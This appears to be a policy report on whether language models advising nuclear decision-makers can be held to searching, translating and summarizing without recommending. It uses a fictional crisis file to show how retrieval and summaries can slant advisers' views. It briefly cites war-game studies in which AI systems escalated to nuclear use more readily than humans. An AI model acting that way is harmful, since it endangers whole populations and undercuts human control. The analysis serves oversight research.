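# Where retrieval and summarization end and recommendation begins in nuclear advisory roles

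## How information reaches a leader in a nuclear crisis, and the proposed rule for language models

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, orders and controls its nuclear forces. In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but what the president knows at that moment has come through many other people and systems. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, most of which also serve conventional forces.

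Language models are AI systems trained on text that produce text in response to requests. The US military already uses them to work through intelligence reports, which raises the question of how involved they should be in nuclear decisions. Under one proposed rule, the information-only rule, a language model may search, translate and summarize crisis information for leaders and their advisers, but may not recommend what to do. The rule assumes that informing people can be separated from advising them, and whether it can depends a good deal on how leaders reach a nuclear decision.

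### From sensor to order

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Force management means assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means developing and modifying plans for using nuclear weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting, maintaining, assessing and distributing information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that go into a decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. Force direction means carrying out that decision.

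When a satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, software tracks the object and estimates its path, and operators check the reading against other sensors. At NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, a program called Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. People still interpret the result because, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a machine may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a real threat. People also have to check that the sensor is working, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

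Analysts then compare the sensor data with intelligence reports, intercepted messages and what diplomats have heard, and write down what they think is happening and how sure they are. The president confers with senior advisers, in person or over a secure line. Military officers describe the options, which planners have mostly worked out long before, and the president picks one or none. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), the process still depends on the president's spoken order, which officers pass down the hierarchy.

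The best-known timetable is also the shortest: launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to reach its target, and in that time the state must detect the attack, confirm it, confer and give the order. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) estimates that the president has tens of minutes at best, possibly far less, and some options expire during that time. Other confrontations may build over days or weeks, as Shanahan notes, so leaders can send questions back to their analysts, wait for another satellite pass, or telephone the other side.

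The difference matters for a rule about language models because a model has most to offer in a crisis that lasts several days. In a launch-on-warning case, the evidence is mainly radar tracks and infrared readings, which specialized software handles, and nobody has time to read much. Over several days, the evidence comes as text: informants' reports, translated intercepts, embassy cables, allied assessments, and press statements. No president could read it all, and probably no small group of advisers could either. The two timetables are not separate, because an adviser who has spent three days reading summaries that lean toward the view that an attack is coming will probably interpret a radar warning on the fourth day differently from one who has not.

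### The rule and its appeal

The usual argument for using AI in this process is speed. In the January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense covered, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves less time for the judgment that follows. On this view, computers should do the sorting and classifying so that people can concentrate on judgment, which they do best. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, the command responsible for nuclear forces, had made a similar argument a few months earlier. He told an intelligence conference that AI could inform commanders faster but must never make the decisions for them.

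The information-only rule gives this general sentiment a definite boundary. It is attractive because staff no longer have to wait for a translator or dig through a database when time is short, and no adviser receives a model's recommendation on whether to fire. Responsibility stays with officials who can answer for their advice. A recommendation also looks easy to recognize. "Raise the alert level" is one, and "two launchers have left their shelters" is not, so an inspector should be able to tell from a model's output whether it broke the rule.

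Some critics would reject even what the rule permits. Paul Scharre, who once led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, answered Mineiro that nobody has data on nuclear war from which an AI system could learn. Such a system might perform well through years of peace and then fail in the first real crisis, after its users had stopped checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Scharre was speaking mainly of systems that detect attacks, and language models have become far more capable since then. A model can also summarize cables competently without any record of past nuclear wars. But the worry about misplaced trust still applies, because a long run of good summaries in peacetime is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a crisis, when the other side may be planting false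 reports.

In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, judged even the most advanced language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That judgment is more than a year old, and its criticism of brittleness is now more out of date than its criticism of opacity. If Shanahan is right, the information-only rule is too permissive, whether or not information can be kept separate from recommendation in practice.

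### Four stages of automation

Engineers and psychologists were drawing a similar boundary long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They started from the observation that automation does not simply take over a person's task but changes what the person does. Their model splits the work into four stages:

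1. Acquiring information: pointing a sensor, or fetching a document.
2. Analyzing information: combining sources, drawing inferences, working out what the data mean.
3. Selecting a decision: choosing among possible actions.
4. Carrying out the action.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied the model to military command and used the THAAD missile defense system as an example. THAAD has fairly high automation for acquiring information, analyzing it and selecting a decision, but low automation for carrying out the action, so that a person controls the shot.

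The information-only rule places its cut between analysis and the selection of a decision. Searching belongs to the acquisition of information. Translating and summarizing belong to acquisition or analysis, depending on how much interpretation they involve, and recommending belongs to selection. The familiar promise of a "human in the loop" usually sits later in the sequence. When Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara assured an audience in 2025 that the human deciding on nuclear use would always be the president, as TWZ reported, that assurance left room for a machine to tell the president what it would choose. The information-only rule closes that room. (The exact wording of national pledges is a separate matter, and some of it reaches further back than Gebara's remark.)

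The rule is also stricter than the advice that Parasuraman and colleagues drew from their model. They thought designers could automate the acquisition and analysis of information to a very high level, especially with reliable algorithms. For decisions that put lives at risk, they advised a moderate level of automation, with a person taking part throughout and making the final choice. A designer who followed this advice could still let a machine propose a course of action to a commander, provided the commander was free to refuse it and had done some of the thinking. Banning recommendations outright in nuclear crises therefore needs a further justification, which may be the stakes or the shortage of time to question a recommendation.

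Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point to two properties of information aids that make it reasonable to draw the line between analysis and selection. An information aid typically doesn't assign values to the possible courses of action, so the user still has to work out which is better. It also leaves the raw data in view, so the user has a chance to notice a mistake. A map display that adds distances to a list of enemy units has both properties. A language model's summary has at most one. Even if it assigns no value to any option, it replaces the source material, and a reader in a hurry sees only the summary.

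Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulation in which a program showed an operator a list of possible pairings of friendly and enemy units, with facts about each pairing. The researchers classed this as information automation. When the program ranked the pairings by priority, they classed it as low-level decision automation. Under their scheme, an unranked list of possible actions counts as information, but ranking it makes it a decision aid, even without an explicit recommendation. A rule that bans only explicit recommendations would allow both lists.

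US nuclear doctrine also lacks a clear boundary between informing and recommending. Its definitions of situation monitoring and decision-making both include the word "assessment". This is reasonable for a human staff, whose members keep reassessing the evidence while they discuss what to do. But it means that nobody can apply the information-only rule by allowing language models into situation monitoring and keeping them out of decision-making. The line has to fall within the staff's work, and perhaps within a single document.

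### What is in use and what is only planned

There is little public evidence about AI near nuclear weapons, and much of it concerns AI other than language models. Early-warning systems have long used rule-based software to identify a launch and pass the finding to operators for validation. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI in NC3 up to September 2025 as narrow, with each system doing one bounded job, though they count translation and analysis among those jobs. Shanahan wrote that same month that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He presumably meant newer kinds of AI, since older kinds were already in use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described the integration of AI into nuclear systems as under way. That claim is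 about AI in general and does not establish that a language model is used at any step between warning and order.

The evidence is firmer in the related field of intelligence work. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. One of the systems involved was Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis among Claude's classified uses in a February 2026 statement, according to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders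 military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a person familiar with the military's use of Claude said its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize the findings and find relevant information faster than an analyst could.

The information-only rule would allow almost exactly those tasks. In the same story, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still in the loop and AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. This is an outsider's rough figure, but it suggests how much summarizing and sorting can set the pace of a campaign even when no machine chooses a strike.

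Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), its dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis over a hypothetical case in which the military would use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. In early March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A March 6 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense.

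The memo allows exemptions, but none specifically for nuclear uses. Davies alone can grant them, for mission-critical work that has no viable alternative, and only to units that submit a plan for reducing the risk. According to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), Davies directed officials to give priority in the removal to systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. The removal was still going on in July, when the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by September 1, according to memos obtained by Breaking Defense (2026).

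An order to remove a product from nuclear weapons systems does not prove that the product was in them, because a security office might issue the same order as a precaution. Contractors worried about stray pieces of Anthropic's open-source code in software that may have nothing to do with advising anyone. Removing one company's models also does not take language models out of intelligence work, since OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified network within hours of the break.

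Other links between AI companies and the nuclear establishment concern research. OpenAI has arranged for cleared researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories to test its models, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on the risk that models could spread weapons knowledge. Saltini and colleagues treat these partnerships as a sign that advanced AI is probably already entering NC3. That inference is weak, because testing a model on physics problems at a weapons laboratory is very different from using one to brief the president.

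Much of the rest is still only planned. In late 2024 Cotton said that decision-support tools were under development and that he wanted to offer the president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. His examples of what AI would do were informational, such as handling surveillance products and reporting the status of forces, so it is unclear whether a machine or a human staff would write the options. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for some 60 disconnected maintenance systems for its Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* (2026). That plan concerns force management and raises few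 of the problems discussed here.

If language models are used mostly in ordinary intelligence analysis, a rule that applies only inside NC3 will not cover most of their use, and Shanahan's argument depends on this point. For example, an analyst with no nuclear duties might use a model to summarize a set of reports. The summary goes into a broader assessment, which then reaches the people who prepare nuclear options, and none of them knows that a model was used. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. The information-only rule would need a similar requirement, because officials cannot hold a model to the permitted tasks if they do not know it was used.

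### A fictional crisis file

An invented case lets us follow the same evidence through each kind of task. A president's staff suspects that a nuclear-armed rival is preparing to launch missiles from one of its bases. The rival has not launched any missiles. The staff has collected twelve reports over two days, and the president will meet advisers in an hour.

| Report | Origin | Content | Suggests |
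|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informant near the base | Crews have orders to prepare a launch | Attack |
| 2 | Allied intelligence service | The same claim, from the same informant | Attack |
| 3 | Embassy cable | The same claim, credited to "a local contact" (the same informant) | Attack |
| 4 | Daily intelligence bulletin | The same claim, with no source given | Attack |
| 5 | Satellite photograph | Fuel trucks beside two launchers | Attack |
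| 6 | Infrared satellite | Unusual heat at a third launcher | Attack |
| 7 | Radio intercept, translated | An order to bring crews to "readiness" | Attack |
| 8 | Rival's public notice | Airspace closed for a military drill | Exercise |
| 9 | Military attaché | The same unit held a drill in the same week last year | Exercise |
| 10 | Radio intercept, translated | Officers discuss how umpires will score the crews | Exercise |
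| 11 | Satellite operators | The infrared satellite has given false heat readings since yesterday | Sensor fault |
| 12 | Listening station | A receiver fault has lost six hours of radio traffic | Sensor fault |

Seven reports suggest an attack, three suggest an exercise and two report sensor faults. Reports 1 to 4 all originate with one informant, so there are only four separate sources for an attack and three for an exercise. The wording of report 4 doesn't show its link to the informant, and a reader would have to trace the claim through the bulletin's own files to find it. Report 11 casts doubt on the heat reading in report 6, and an analyst who set that reading aside would have three sources for each explanation. Fuel trucks and a readiness order fit a realistic drill about as well as they fit a real launch, and the word translated as "readiness" in report 7 is also the rival's ordinary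 term for a practice alert. The gap in report 12 could contain an order to attack or more talk about umpires.

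## What existing pledges and proposals say about informing a nuclear decision

None of the main public pledges on human control of nuclear weapons mentions summarization by a language model, such as condensing the twelve reports in the crisis file into one paragraph that the president's advisers read instead of the reports. The 2022 pledges included the word "informing", which could cover this use, but most of the governments and legislators who have written on the subject since then have left the word out.

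### Where the word came from

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body led by Eric Schmidt, recommended in its 2021 final report that the government restrict AI in decisions to employ nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who had worked with the commission, took the idea to the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, he recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials thought the promise strange, but it slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because they had more pressing things to argue about.

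The resulting sentence commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, adds that the sentence appears in a paragraph about unintended escalation. That may be why it covers informing a decision as well as executing one, since a false alarm could start an unintended nuclear war. But neither man says who added "informing", and the promise McGuire remembers proposing covered only decisions.

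In a joint working paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States promised "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. The wording is nearly the same as in the American Nuclear Posture Review of that year. Vaddi remembers the two allies following the American review, but by the dates in Lin (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the working paper became public first, on July 29, and the review on October 27. As Shanahan points out, the paper never mentions AI, and the three governments presented the promise as long-standing policy. It covers language models only because it isn't limited to any particular technology. Britain's own defense AI strategy, from June 2022, is more loosely worded. It promises human political control however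 Britain uses AI in its strategic systems.

The State Department then used the phrase in its draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington wanted other countries to adopt. The draft listed human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions as a best practice. The published version omits that clause and does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan, who reports the deletion, gives no reason for it. In Lin's reading, the remaining text depends on words such as "responsible" and "appropriate", which each state may interpret for itself.

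### Whether a summary counts as "informing"

On a natural reading of the 2022 review, writing the one paragraph that the advisers will rely on is an action critical to informing the president, so it requires a human in the loop. The review does not define what that person has to do. The human might be an analyst who checks each sentence against the twelve reports, a duty officer who skims the paragraph and passes it on, or the adviser who receives it. The working paper's phrase "control and involvement", which nobody has defined either, seems to require more, because someone who merely receives a text hardly controls it.

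The word "critical" leaves another gap. A ministry could exempt translation by classifying it as clerical work. The word "readiness" in report 7 would then reach the president's staff without a human checking the translation, even though it matters a good deal whether the word refers to a launch or a drill.

The 2022 wording also does not separate a summary from a recommendation. Both inform a decision in the ordinary sense of the word, so a machine could supply "two launchers have left their shelters" and "raise the alert level" under the same conditions. Unlike the information-only rule, the pledges call for a person to be involved in producing the information, but they place fewer limits on what the machine may tell the president.

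In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyze and interpret vast streams of data. The remark does not establish that language models do this work. But interpreting data counts as informing under almost any definition, and the public cannot tell what the human in the loop does. Vaddi cites a Pentagon spokesperson's assurance in 2026 that a human must still be in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons. That assurance covers the decision itself, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon still considers itself bound to keep a human in the loop for the work that informs it.

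### Narrower promises after 2022

American officials spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi describes this as much simpler and less expansive than the American statement, and calls it the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement. The Chinese account, as Lin quotes it, adds "instead of AI". Shanahan goes further than the wording supports, describing the two leaders as agreeing that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. The statement doesn't cover the execution of a launch or the information given to the person deciding. A state could have a language model write the entire briefing and end it with a recommendation without contradicting the statement, as long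 as a person made the decision.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense authorization act, takes up the other half of the 2022 phrase. It first lists areas where Congress thinks AI could help, including the security of early-warning networks and the efficiency of planning. It then makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. A positive human action is a step that a person has to take before anything happens, such as turning a key. Vaddi thinks this may go beyond the earlier pledges, because it could require a deliberate act from every commander to whom a president delegates part of the decision.

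The gain from the FY2025 NDAA's section on AI and nuclear weapons is limited to executing a decision. The section does not use the word "informing", and Congress treats warning and planning mainly as opportunities for AI. The advocacy group Encode, which worked with congressional offices on the provision, reads it the same way in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that AI may enter early warning and strategic communications while final authorization stays with people. The section also has little legal force. Its first half is a "sense of Congress", which only expresses an opinion, and its second half says what AI "should not" do but sets no penalty and gives no office the job of checking compliance.

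### The General Assembly resolution

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on December 1, 2025. In it, member states demanded human control and oversight over NC3 systems as a whole, including any that contain AI. Because NC3 includes warning and the flow of information to leaders, the demand covers informing a decision, though it doesn't use the word "informing". That word appears in the preamble, where the Assembly took note of the Chinese-American formula and then of the French and British one. It credited the second formula to France and Britain alone, although the United States had joined them in the 2022 working paper.

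The preamble also comes closer than any of the earlier pledges to describing a slanted summary. The Assembly worried about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about inaccurate or misleading AI outputs. But it asks the nuclear powers only to publish policies affirming human control and oversight, and affirming that NC3 systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. A model could summarize the evidence and recommend a strike without initiating the decision.

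Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee that handles disarmament approved the draft on November 6 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly later voted 118 to 9 in favor, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

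France and Britain thus voted against a text that repeated their own pledge. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) collect the explanations in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature to discuss the matter in the Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose. These objections are compatible with keeping a person in charge of a launch, but they suggest that several governments want to keep their freedom to use AI in the stages before it, where a rule about summaries would apply.

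The resolution is not legally binding. Mennesson and Harjani still count it as progress because it put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda, but they note that states have not yet agreed on what counts as human control or oversight.

### Proposals in Congress in 2026

Most of the year's nuclear proposals in Congress concern the launch or the choice of targets. Senator Elissa Slotkin's March bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that the decision to launch should rest solely with the commander in chief. The ban does not quite match that rationale, because a president could decide to launch on an AI's advice and leave the execution to officers.

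In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would prohibit AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Days earlier, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed prohibiting AI in nuclear targeting, but the draft would not do so. The ban also does not mention decisions to stop using nuclear weapons, which the 2022 review covered. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House had passed its own version of the act by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's text. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of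 AI* urged Congress to include limits on military AI in the final law.

Senator Gillibrand's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is relevant to the information-only rule because it would put combining intelligence and recommending a target under the same safeguards, without distinguishing between them. Besides the ban on targeting and launch announced in her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), the bill would create a class of "high-consequence" uses of AI, including any use relating to NC3 and decision support in time-sensitive operations. The class also includes AI that supports lethal targeting through "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". Before the Pentagon could deploy a system in this class, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests, that its known limitations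 were on record and that it kept logs for later review.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) groups the tasks differently. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in which AI can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". It does not cover briefings, but its list includes prioritizing alongside recommending and omits summarizing reports.

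The table compares the main texts. Summaries and recommendations share a column because none of the texts treats them differently.

| Text | What must remain human | Effect on machine-written summaries and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A place "in the loop" for critical actions in informing and executing the decision | Needs a human somewhere in the process, if the output counts as critical |
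| French, British and US working paper, 2022 | "Control and involvement" in the same kinds of action | The same, with a somewhat stronger human role |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | None |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Control and oversight of NC3 systems | Needs undefined oversight, and only inside NC3 |
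| Senate committee's nuclear ban, 2026 draft | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | None |

### McGuire, Lin and Shanahan on where the limit belongs

McGuire would keep the narrow version, which requires a human to make the first decision to use a nuclear weapon. He thinks it would be "profoundly wrong" to broaden this to "no AI in NC3", because early warning and detection have so much to gain from AI. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and doing so could set off a chain of events that nobody wants. McGuire also thinks the United States gives up little by leaving this decision to a human, because the president has a few minutes to decide, though very stressful ones, and the country has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. Elsewhere, automation promises so much military advantage that he sees no other clear place for a red line, except perhaps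 at fully autonomous weapons with nuclear warheads. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects commanders, and probably AI systems, to make many of the decisions.

This limit permits recommendations. Vaddi gives the example of a large nuclear war, in which a system could advise that some targets matter little to the president's political aim or were destroyed in earlier strikes. No staff could keep track of all that by hand. Vaddi still regards nuclear use as a political decision, in which a president has to weigh things that targeting analysis leaves out.

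McGuire's argument about what is lost by keeping the decision human may also apply to advice. For the first decision, officers already describe options that planners have worked out in advance, so a president loses rather little by not getting a machine's recommendation. McGuire also mentions war-game studies in which AI systems turned to nuclear weapons more readily than people did, though he expects that newer models may behave differently. He offers these studies as a reason to keep the decision human, but they are equally a reason to distrust a machine's advice about it. Someone who accepts his reasoning could therefore accept the information-only rule for first use. The reasoning is weaker for a long war with hundreds of targets, where a president would lose more by going without the advice.

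Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford, thinks the existing pledges are useful but too vague, and gives an example of how a state could keep them and still automate most of the process. In the example, an automated system takes in satellite and radar readings and produces a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader, with no other people in the chain of command. The leader makes the decision, so there is a human in the loop. But the leader has only the system's output to go on, and automation bias makes a high-confidence recommendation hard to reject. Lin adds that governments have not made clear whether "the loop" includes assessing warning data or making recommendations.

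The information-only rule would remove the last step in this chain, the recommendation, but a leader who received a summary instead would depend on the machine just as much. Lin's other example shows the same problem. In November 1979 a training tape got into an operational US warning computer and produced a false alarm, and someone had to look outside the sensor data to find the mistake. Lin argues that an AI system whose only job was to combine sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. The system could have made that mistake without recommending anything.

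Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", which at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already uses the second phrase, but the Arms Control Association notes that it has lacked a clear definition there. Lin's tests for lower-risk uses of AI are more specific, and include whether people have time to review the output, whether they can check it against a known truth, and whether work can continue if the AI fails. By these tests, a summary written on the second day of a crisis, with the twelve reports attached, is much safer than one written eight minutes before impact. In either case, a sentence about what the rival intends can't be checked against a known truth, whether or not advice follows it. Lin's limit would therefore fall partly within the permitted tasks, though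 he considers recommending courses of action especially risky because it so often depends on complex judgment.

Shanahan focuses on an earlier stage of the process, where he thinks people neglect the danger of false confidence in the information leaders receive. Automatic launch is among the gravest dangers, but people understand it well and can ban it fairly easily. His judgment that language models are unfit for this kind of intelligence analysis, and his call for disclosure, are part of a larger argument that AI can shape an assessment unnoticed, whether through language models, image-recognition programs, surveillance sensors or conventional weapon systems. Errors can compound as one system's output becomes another's input, and in a crisis officials may have no time to ask how AI affected what they are reading.

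In the crisis file, Reports 1 to 4 look like four sources but come from one informant. Assessments from several agencies could likewise seem to confirm one another if the agencies had all used the same language model to interpret ambiguous evidence. Staff could allow for this only if they knew about the shared model. A promise about the final decision would not help, nor would a ban on recommendations, since each agency had asked only for information. Shanahan therefore wants governments to trace how AI outside NC3 could affect nuclear decisions.

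Shanahan also worries about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. He expects enforcing prohibitions on them to be much harder than directing them toward particular tasks. The information-only rule includes such a prohibition, along with a list of permitted tasks.

The main objection to excluding language models from this work is that tired people would do it instead. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the ChinaTalk discussion, doubted that a sleep-deprived 25-year-old would go on doing intelligence synthesis better than AI agents, and expected the agents to be more thorough within five or ten years. Shanahan partly agrees. He expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work, and calls people permanently fallible. His case for exclusion therefore weakens as the models improve, but staff would still need to know which passages a model wrote to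 decide which ones need a second look.

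## Searching and translating: what is found and how it is worded

Search and translation both involve choices that can change what the president's advisers believe before anyone has written a summary, and the advisers rarely see the alternatives. Of the tasks that the information-only rule permits, these two look the least like advice, because they only pass on what someone else wrote or said.

### One search through the crisis file

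Suppose an officer asks a language model for signs that a rival is preparing an attack. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, a separate program, the retriever, finds a few passages in the store of documents, and the model writes its answer from those without reading the rest.

The first choice is how to word the query. The officer's question already asks for evidence on one side, and the model may shorten it to something like "attack preparation, launch orders". A query about what the crews at the base are doing could also have returned evidence of an exercise.

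The system's designers must also decide how to split documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. If the embassy cable in report 3 makes its claim in the second paragraph and describes the "local contact" in the ninth, the retriever may return the claim without the description.

The retriever then scores each passage for its similarity to the query. It turns both texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) using a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. A score near 1 means a close match. Whoever picks the network decides what counts as similar, and similarity is not the same as importance. Report 11, on the false heat readings, undermines report 6, but it probably reads like a maintenance log and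 has little in common with a question about an attack.

Finally, the system returns the highest-scoring passages, up to a limit that someone has set. With a limit of five, this search could return reports 1 to 5, which all suggest an attack, although the full file has seven reports that suggest an attack and five that do not. Four of the returned reports come from the same informant, so the officer sees five agreeing reports from only two sources. Links to the originals would not help much, because the informant's four reports would appear as four different documents.

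The model never receives the other seven reports, so its answer cannot include the umpires or the faulty satellite. The answer could be accurate throughout and contain no recommendation. If the officer had asked for signs of an exercise, the same system would probably have ranked reports 8, 9 and 10 at the top.

A current model could read twelve short reports in full, which would be the better design for a file this small. Retrieval matters when the store holds thousands of documents. Newer systems can also search several times and revise the query between searches, which helps if one of the searches is for the innocent explanation.

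### What retrievers score highly

Similarity scoring also has known biases, and *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) defines four. Retrievers tend to give higher scores to short documents than to long ones with the same evidence, to exact word matches than to paraphrases, to documents with the relevant material near the beginning, and to documents that repeat the key names.

The definitions come from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built pairs of documents to test each bias separately and then in combination. When several biases favored a synthetic document that did not contain the answer, the retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10 percent of the time. Language models that received the misleading documents did 34 percent worse than models that received no documents. These results show that a search can make an answer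 worse than no search would, but they are not error rates for a current intelligence system, because the researchers designed the pairs to be hard and the retrievers they named, Dragon+ and Contriever, are no longer new.

An informant's short report that uses the words "prepare a launch" has several of these advantages over a long training schedule. Fayyaz and colleagues studied repetition within a single document. Reports 1 to 4 raise a separate problem, since four versions of one claim will get similar scores and can fill most of the list.

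After retrieval, the model selects among the results. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026), a model picked the three most relevant of seven to ten search results and summarized them. The experimenters shuffled the results' web addresses, titles, text extracts or order and checked whether the model still picked the same ones. For GPT-5 mini, the addresses mattered more than the extracts' content. Human analysts also give weight to where a report comes from, often with good reason. In the crisis file, though, this habit could favor report 4, because a daily intelligence bulletin looks authoritative even when it repeats an informant's claim without naming a source.

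### Whether the order of results changes minds

Most of the evidence on ranking traces back to Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*. They ran five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, and found that biased rankings could shift voting preferences. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6 percent noticed the bias, and those who did shifted further, on average, than the others.

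*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the design on topics other than elections, using data from 2016. The 1,137 participants had no strong views on their topic, which was artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. They could use a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. In the AI experiment, the search results for everyone contained the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favorable to AI first, another saw them last, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

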